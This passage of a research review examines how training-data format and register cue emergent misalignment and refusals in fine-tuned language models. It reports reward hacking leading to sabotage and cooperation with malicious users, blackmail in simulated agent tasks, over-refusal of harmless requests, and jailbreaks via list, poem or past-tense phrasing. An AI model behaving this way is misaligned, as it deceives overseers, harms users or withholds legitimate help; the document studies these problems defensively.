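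The cue can be more arbitrary than a topic. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice, and every request included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. When unrelated questions included the instruction, the models gave misaligned answers to 12.2–22.8% of them, compared with at most 1.0% without it. In another experiment, an instruction to begin with a stock phrase about a duck had a similar effect, as did variations on the phrase.

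Saxena used no harmless examples, so a model doesn't need a contrast between good and bad data to learn a fault that appears only with a cue. This makes sense because the models had already learned to behave well in ordinary chat, and every new example contained the cue.

These experiments suggest that a model can use almost any feature that distinguishes the flawed training examples as a cue for misalignment. Code is one such feature, but there is no sign that register has a special role. Another of Dubiński and colleagues' cues is closer to an ordinary change of register. After they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mix of chat and bad security advice, asking it to explain things to a complete beginner increased misalignment. The intended audience is part of what defines a register, though they chose this cue because it was related to the training data.

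A direct test would keep the topic fixed and vary the register. A researcher could train a model on baking advice written both as chat and as Python programs, with dangerous instructions only in the programs. If the model then misbehaved on unrelated questions only when they were written as code, the topic could not be the cause. Reversing the design, with the dangerous instructions only in chat, would show whether code is a stronger cue than prose. Repeating the test with lab reports and conversations would avoid the complication that code has a formal grammar.

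### Topic compared with task

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of topic and task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one combination at a time, and tested them on all 12.

Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. For example, bad medical tutoring would tend to affect financial tutoring more than medical critique. The fish recipes are consistent with this because the safe recipes involved the same task, so topic was the distinguishing cue.

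A text's purpose is part of its situation of use, so a prompt's task is closer to register than its topic is. However, all the prompts were chat messages. Some tasks also leave less room for harm; for example, a summary has to follow its source. A judge model rated how much room each prompt left for a harmful but coherent answer, and prompts with higher ratings tended to produce more misalignment.

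### Similarity inside the model

If a model responds to any resemblance to its training data, its activations might predict which prompts will trigger bad behaviour. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) tested this on two Qwen2.5 models in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*. Inoculation prompting adds to the training examples an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues had found that other instructions, including harmless ones, could bring the behaviour back.

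Kwon and colleagues trained the models on harmful advice with such an instruction, then tested them with many different system prompts. For each prompt, they compared the model's activations just before its answer with the average activations for the training examples. The Spearman correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger one. Textual similarity between the training instruction and the system prompt correlated less strongly with that rate, at 0.67 and 0.51.

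The study used the layer with the highest correlation, which gives the activations some advantage. It is also correlational, so it doesn't establish that similar activations cause the misbehaviour. But it suggests how register could matter even when prompts share few words, because two prompts in the same register might still produce similar activations.

Li and colleagues found that they could predict misalignment before any fine-tuning by measuring how far prompts were from the training data in the original model's activations. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, more distant prompts produced less misalignment after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73. They averaged the results over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out differences between individual prompts and probably strengthens the correlation.

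The same measure, overall distance, failed to predict misalignment on paraphrases, with correlations of −0.23, −0.03 and 0.07 in three models. A change of register is more like a paraphrase than a change of subject, so overall distance may also predict the effect of register poorly. A direction fitted to predict misalignment did better on the paraphrases, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.42.

### Changing the format of the training data

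Li and colleagues also changed the format of the flawed examples, rewriting bad medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences as Python functions, and insecure code as advice about programming. For instance, a question about someone's favourite music became a request for a function that returns the answer. Misalignment on the eight standard questions fell by an average of 52.5%.

The form of the training data therefore affects how far a fault spreads. For the medical and aesthetic data, the simplest explanation is that the standard questions are chat, so they no longer resembled the training examples. The paper is inconsistent about insecure code. Its introduction says that advice causes more misalignment than code, but its results describe a fall in misalignment in both directions.

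Moving the training data into code may also have hidden some misalignment instead of preventing it. Li and colleagues report rates only for the standard questions, and Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that asking the questions in code could produce more misaligned answers. The rewriting also changed the content a little. In one example, the advice version of some insecure code adds that fixing the flaw would be unnecessary fuss.

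Their comparison of activations provides further evidence. For each fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B, they computed a misalignment direction and measured its cosine similarity to the direction from the model trained on ordinary medical advice.

| Training data | Same content as medical advice? | Same format? | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic preferences in chat | no | yes | 0.80 |
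| Medical advice as code | yes | no | 0.46 |
| Aesthetic preferences as code | no | no | −0.12 |

Here format mattered more than content, though both had an effect. In an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%. A fix based on misalignment in one format could therefore increase misalignment in another.

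### Features for satire and for explanation

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment by comparing sparse autoencoder features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. Of the features that became more active, they picked the ten that steered misalignment most strongly. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Others respond to satirical bad advice, sarcasm in reported speech, fan fiction and scathing reviews. Adding these features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

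OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines features that became less active. Several respond to explanatory writing, to answers in question-and-answer text, or to advice. The feature that weakened most responds to explanatory writing on the web and, in chat, to the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, and their answers remained coherent.

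Many of these features correspond to kinds of text. Wang and colleagues interpret the main ones as personas, or characters the model can play, but some could equally represent registers or genres, since a model that moves from explanation to satire changes its character and its way of writing. The features are named mostly from the texts that activate them, a method that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed can be misleading.

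Neither study tested whether a code-like prompt weakens the assistant feature. A researcher could test this by measuring the feature in Dubiński and colleagues' models with and without the Python instruction. If the feature dropped only with the instruction, the researcher could restore it in that context to see whether the drop contributes to the misaligned answers.

### Chat safety training and agent tasks

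The Anthropic study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) used more realistic training. The researchers trained models on coding tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning, and the models learned to reward hack, which means getting high scores by cheating instead of solving the problem. The models then showed broader misalignment, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

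Dubiński and colleagues next gave the models safety training based on chat-like prompts. They report that misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the original effect remained in some tests with agent tasks. For example, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of runs on such a test would still misbehave in up to 28%.

This would be expected if safety training works best in contexts that resemble it. But it doesn't isolate the effect of register, because agent tasks also involve tools, longer sequences of steps and different goals. The broader misalignment has also been hard to reproduce. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models consistently learned to cheat but became misaligned only inconsistently, according to the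 summary of the results in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*.

Researchers deliberately created all the misaligned models described above, by training them on insecure code, bad advice or poisonous recipes, or by letting them learn to cheat. For some of this work, OpenAI turned off the safety filters that normally apply to fine-tuning. These experiments show what training can do, but not how often released models have these faults. Developers could introduce such faults by accident, because ordinary post-training data can also contain unintended links between format and behaviour.

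Anthropic has described a related problem in which leading models, not deliberately made misaligned, sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmail in simulated agent tasks. It attributes this behaviour in Claude largely to gaps in safety training. At the time of Claude 4, that training consisted mostly of chat and included no examples of agents using tools. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests.

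## How training data create and can reduce the dependence on register

Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, such as solving maths problems, writing code or refusing harmful requests. The prompts in one dataset often share features unrelated to its purpose, such as a formal tone or a particular layout. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, call each dataset a chunk. They found that a model can learn to produce a chunk's behaviour whenever a prompt has the chunk's incidental features.

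Suppose a developer trains a model on coding problems in formal English and on casual questions about cooking. The model could learn to write code when someone asks for it, or whenever someone uses formal English. Both rules fit the data, but they give different results when a user asks in formal English about something else, such as why a loaf failed to rise.

Conditional misalignment probably arises in a similar way. Researchers produced it with deliberately flawed data, whereas each dataset in chunky post-training can be reasonable on its own.

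### Searching for misplaced behaviour

Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF to find these errors. It needs only a model's answers to prompts, so it works on commercial models. A researcher first writes a rubric describing a misplaced behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request. SURF also has a long list of attributes, short descriptions of prompts such as "The query is in Russian".

In each round, SURF picks up to five attributes for each of about 360 prompts, and a language model writes prompts to match. The model under test answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and gives each attribute a weight:

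w(a) = sum of the scores of the kept prompts that have attribute a

SURF picks attributes with higher weights more often in the next round. Suppose three kept prompts score 90, 80 and 70. The first two mention money and the third asks for a poem. "Mentions money" gets a weight of 170 and "asks for a poem" gets 70, so if these were the only attributes, SURF would pick "mentions money" about 71% of the time.

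The researchers typically ran 15 searches in parallel for up to 20 rounds each. For each model and behaviour, the table shows the percentage of the 75 final outputs that broke the rubric.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Unneeded code | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
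| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 15 | 91 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 32 | 39 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 0 | 63 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 88 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 4 | 60 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 47 | 100 | 13 |

These percentages come from a search that keeps the worst results from up to 108,000 prompts (360 × 20 × 15) at the typical settings, so they don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The 100% for Sonnet 4.5 means that the search found enough unwarranted refusals to fill all 75 places, which could happen even if such refusals were very rare. A score of 0% doesn't rule out a behaviour either. GPT-5.1 scored 0% for unneeded code, but the paper includes a case where it turned a few lines about what to do in different weather into a Python program.

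The failures were repeatable. Murray and colleagues reworded the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts to the Claude models greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

One of the refusals came after a user asked Sonnet 4.5 to write a PHP function called `purchaseVoucher` that did the same thing as an existing function, `getInvoiceList`. The model called the request "extremely dangerous and likely illegal" and warned about access to financial data. The request is a little odd, since buying a voucher and listing invoices are different tasks, but that would justify a question rather than a refusal.

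Murray and colleagues attribute the refusal to financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher", but they could not check this because Anthropic's training data are private. If they are right, the cue was in the program's names, which are written for human readers. The example also shows that code can trigger refusals as well as weaken them.

### Tracing a failure to its source

They could check explanations for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training Llama 3.1 on public data. In their second tool, TURF, a language model first writes ten attributes for every training prompt and ten for every training answer. TURF then groups similar prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters.

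To trace a failure, TURF takes the attribute of the bad answer that best explains what went wrong, such as "provides extensive code examples". It finds the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among the matching prompts. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failed prompt whose cluster has the highest count.

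Post-training data can link a feature of register to an unrelated behaviour, and Tülu 3 is a clear example. SURF found that the model sometimes wrote unrequested code when a prompt used formal vocabulary. TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset. This distribution matters because a high count alone could just mean that an attribute is common throughout the data.

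Refusals can have equally narrow triggers. In several of Tülu 3's training examples, the assistant refused to give technical details of the iPhone 13, apparently to teach the model to protect confidential information. The model instead learned to refuse a range of harmless questions about the phone.

Two further tests changed the form of questions but not their content. Adding LaTeX, a typesetting code for mathematics, made Tülu 3 use a Python maths library about 50% more often. The model couldn't run Python, so it invented results and its accuracy fell. The other test put 1,500 logic questions into a layout that usually goes with short answers in Tülu 3's training data. The model's answers became 70% shorter and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B's performance barely changed on the same questions, so the layout hadn't simply made them harder.

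### Changing the data

Tülu 3's training data include a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to challenge false assumptions. Roughly 250 of these prompts ask when someone invented a thing they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. To show that the data cause such errors, Murray and colleagues trained models on altered versions of the data.

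Removing the false questions made the models less likely to reject true claims, and so did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. In every version, the models still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Leaving out the rest of the dataset also reduced this error, so it didn't come only from the 250 questions.

Adding true questions works because the format no longer predicts the answer. Refusal that depends on register might be fixed in the same way, if the training data in each register included both harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers.

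Later training doesn't reliably fix these errors. In Tülu 3, preference tuning and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned links and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions also had these links. The experiments with altered data stopped after supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how well the improvements last through later training.

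### Harmless lists and harmful lists

Xiao and colleagues, who measured the effect of style patterns on 36 models, also tested whether harmless training data could create that effect. They reduced 1,000 ordinary instructions, none about lists or poems, to their core intent, then added a request for a list or a poem. GPT-4o wrote the answers, and the researchers removed any with safety-related content. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each version and tested it on their 2,134 harmful requests in several styles.

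Fine-tuning on harmless data made the model more vulnerable in every style, but the attack success rate rose most when the harmful requests had the same style as the training data. For example, training on lists made the model more likely to answer harmful requests for lists. The same happened with poems, news stories and legal documents. Adding instructions without a style pattern to the training data largely prevented the increase.

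After training on instructions that began with "Create a list to", the model also became more vulnerable to harmful requests that asked for a list in other words. Training on instructions that only began with "Create" had a much smaller effect. The model seems to have learned to associate the requested form, not just the opening phrase, with complying.

The experiment is good evidence that an imbalance in training data can make refusal depend on style. It is less clear how much the result explains about released models, whose developers use far more varied data. In the experiment, training on varied styles caused the smallest overall increase in attack success.

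### Matching the safety examples to the style

Xiao and colleagues' fix, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples rewritten to match the style of the training data. If the data consist of requests for poems, the safety examples are harmful requests for poems, paired with refusals. They tested this with 10,000 harmless instructions in each of six styles. The table shows the change in attack success in the trained style for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points.

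| Style of the training data | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | Safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

SafeStyle also lowered attack success in all six styles for a small Qwen model and a Gemma model. Its advantage over safety examples in varied styles was large for poems but negligible for lists. The instructions in the code row asked for functions that explain ordinary topics, such as marketing, so the row tests code as a form of answer more than as a programming task.

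Matching the style of the safety examples to the fine-tuning data mattered less when that data was more varied. On Dolly-15K, a collection of real instructions, fine-tuning without safety examples raised the success rate of attacks on Llama by 41.6 points. With ordinary safety examples, the rate ended 3.7 points below its level before fine-tuning, and with SafeStyle's matched examples it ended 4.5 points below.

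An alternative to matched examples is to limit how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens of an answer. In Llama, this kept attack success within 1 point of its original level in five styles and lowered it in the sixth, but the model usually learned the new style less well. The method failed in Gemma for Shakespearean English, where attack success rose by 26.7 points.

SafeStyle had little effect on how well the models learned each style. On ordinary requests for lists, Llama's win rate against GPT-4o rose by 7.0 points with SafeStyle and by 8.6 points without safety examples. This is some evidence against widespread refusal, because refusing ordinary requests would lower the win rate. But Xiao and colleagues did not test harmless requests that sound dangerous, where extra refusals are most likely.

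### Adding refusals in the past tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured that drawback when they tried to fix the past-tense weakness in GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned it on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation. They then tested it on 50 other harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if GPT-4 classified the answer to any of 20 rewordings as harmful.

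| Share of refusals in the training mix | Past-tense attack success | Refusals of borderline harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on new requests: none of the 50 attacks succeeded, although that result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. Raising the share of refusals in the training data from 2% to 5% eliminated the last third of the successful attacks, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 6% to 22%.

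Every mix contained the same number of refusals, so the difference came from the ordinary conversations, of which there were about 19,300 in the 2% mix and only about 900 in the 30% mix. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect that more data could improve the trade-off. Harmless questions about the past might be the most useful addition, since the model could otherwise learn to refuse questions because they are in the past tense. They did not separately measure how often the model refused such questions, so it may wrongly refuse questions about history more or less often than the table suggests.

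### Refusals that turn into harmful answers

Training on openly harmful data is a harder test of a repair. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, published in November 2026, considers a customer who uses a developer's fine-tuning service to make a coding model write malicious software. In the main experiments, the researchers trained five models on 300 harmful requests with compliant answers. The models then gave harmful answers to an average of 95.1% of requests in three tests of harmful code, up from 52.0%.

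The training data for that result were general harmful requests, not specifically requests for code. In a separate comparison using one coding model, the general data damaged refusal of harmful code more than two cybersecurity datasets did. Safety can therefore break down in code without code-specific training. After the training, probes could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, so the models still had the information they needed to refuse.

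The researchers also found that a model can start to refuse and then comply. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful cybersecurity data and measured, for each of 110 harmful requests, how likely it was to open with a refusal. Of the 68 requests where this probability was between 0.6 and 0.9, 52 got an answer that began as a refusal and became harmful. The same happened for 22 of the 32 requests with a probability of at least 0.9. A test that looked only for an opening such as "I'm sorry" would have counted these answers as safe.

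Their defence, SafeHold, therefore trains the whole refusal. During each update, the developer adds two terms to the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

total loss = loss on the customer's data + 0.6 × anchoring loss + 1.0 × refusal loss

Both terms use eight fixed harmful requests chosen by the developer. The anchoring loss measures how far the model's probabilities for the first token, p, have moved from those of the original model, q:

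D = Σ p × log(p / q)

Suppose the original model gives a refusing token a probability of 0.9 and a complying token 0.1. If both probabilities become 0.5, D is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the probabilities stay the same, D is zero. Minimising the refusal loss raises the probability of each token in a standard two-sentence refusal, given the tokens before it.

| Defence during harmful training | Average attack success |
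|---|---|
| None | 95.1% |
| Anchoring only | 71.9% |
| Anchoring and the first refusal token | 61.7% |
| Full refusal only | 43.3% |
| Anchoring and the full refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% |

The difference between 61.7% and 23.1% shows that training past the first token is useful. It also suggests a weakness in studies that measure a refusal signal only immediately before the answer, because a strong signal there may not last.

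The results depend heavily on the settings. Halving or doubling the weight on the refusal loss raised the average attack success rate in all five models. The comparison of the loss terms used a single random seed, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

SafeHold's models fully refused 2.7% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 4.3% for the original models. If these figures are right, the defence did not increase false refusals. They are harder to trust because the undefended models reportedly refused 59% of the same harmless requests while answering 95% of harmful ones, which is strange for training that rewards compliance.

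### Does covering one register protect others?

The SafeHold result gives some support for transfer. Its eight safety requests came from AdvBench, where most prompts ask for knowledge, yet the defence reduced harmful answers to requests for code. But the refusals were in English in both cases, and the researchers don't report how many of the eight requests asked for code.

Xiao and colleagues tested transfer more directly by training Llama on legal documents and measuring attack success across all six styles. Attack success rose by an average of 56.3 points without a defence. It fell by 1.5 points with 50 safety examples in legal style, so the protection was not limited to that style. Safety examples in varied styles did almost as well, with a fall of 0.9 points. General safety examples may therefore be enough for unfamiliar styles, while matched examples help most with a style that dominates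 the training data.

The same experiment with news stories is harder to interpret. Without a defence, average attack success across styles rose by only 1.6 points, but in the earlier test it rose by 34.2 points in news style alone. Both figures can be right only if attack success fell substantially in some other styles, which conflicts with the finding that harmless fine-tuning made every style more vulnerable.

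Safety training seems to cover changes of wording more easily than changes of subject. *PsychoSafe* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to refuse in a psychologically supportive way in five areas of risk. On one benchmark, the model answered almost no harmful requests across 19 kinds of linguistic change, and it refused fewer harmless requests than before. But on adversarial prompts from outside the five areas, it was much less safe than the original model. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), an agent trained to stay within its authorisation also did so with equivalent wordings and on tasks with different documents and tool expressions.

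Results for tools are mixed. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up a defence using 55 tasks with computer files and tested it on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites. Attack success fell from 41.0–63.4% to 0.0–6.8%, depending on the model. All these tasks involved an agent calling tools, so the test did not measure transfer from chat to tool use. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that refusal learned in text did not always carry over to controlling a robot, though the study used small samples and one wording per task.

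Safety training can therefore work on requests whose form differs from that of the training examples, but none of these studies isolates the effect of register. A researcher could add refusals written as lab reports to the training data, then test the model on matched harmful requests written as lab reports, conversations and unfinished programs. Including harmless requests in all three forms would show whether the model had learned to recognise harm or just to refuse more often.

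### Why safety examples cause false refusals

The wording of refusals in the training data may be part of the reason models refuse harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split typical refusals into a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason for refusing. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, varying only the form of the safety answers. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B then complied with requests from two harmful and two harmless test sets. The harmless requests contain alarming words, such as "shoot" in a question about where to shoot a good photo.

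| Form of the safety answers | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest-Safe | Harmless: OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock statement and reason | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
| Stock statement only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| 15 different statements, with a reason | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Reason only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
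| Reason that names the requested action | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |

Removing the stock statement made the model much more helpful on harmless requests. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 2% to 6% on one test set and stayed the same on the other. On four harder benchmarks that included jailbreaks, average compliance was about the same with and without the statement (21% and 20%). The results for Mistral-7B were similar.

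The friendly opening doesn't mention refusing, but it caused nearly as many false refusals as the stock statement. The model seems to learn a fixed opening easily and then associate it with superficial features of the prompt, such as the word "shoot".

Kim and Kim tested this by adding the stock statement only to answers to requests containing one chosen word. With "shoot", compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 88% to 72%, while compliance for "kill", "drug" and "steal" stayed about the same. For "money", compliance fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the researchers chose any of the other words, so only about 6 of the 24 percentage points are specific to "money".

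These results may explain why the past-tense repair, which used one fixed refusal, led to false refusals. If every past-tense request in the safety data gets the same refusal, training does little to make the model use anything beyond the tense and the topic. Refusals that give a reason specific to each request might provide the same protection with fewer false refusals. Kim and Kim didn't vary the tense or register of the requests, and their models were small, so this remains untested.

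### Finding problems before training

Developers could avoid some repairs by spotting unwanted links in the data first, but people are not very good at this. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to produce 6,575 ordinary-looking datasets that cause unexpected behaviour. Machine-learning researchers who read examples from 64 datasets correctly predicted a resulting behaviour 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. The searches favoured datasets with effects that are hard to predict, so both the researchers and the model might do better on ordinary data.

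The problem also occurs in practice. According to Ye and colleagues, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on a business-skills dataset and later found that the dataset had increased dishonesty. When Claude 4 showed harmful behaviour in agent tasks, Anthropic did not initially know which changes to its safety training would generalise beyond the scenarios it had tested.

Automated checks may help developers find the training examples responsible. *Predictive data debugging*, a method from the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates before training which behaviours a preference dataset will strengthen or weaken, and identifies the examples that cause each change. Goodfire reports that its predictions account for 90% of the variation in what the model learns (R² = 0.9). To detect dependence on register, a developer would need separate predictions for each register, because an average could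 hide a fall in refusal that affects only code or only formal prose.
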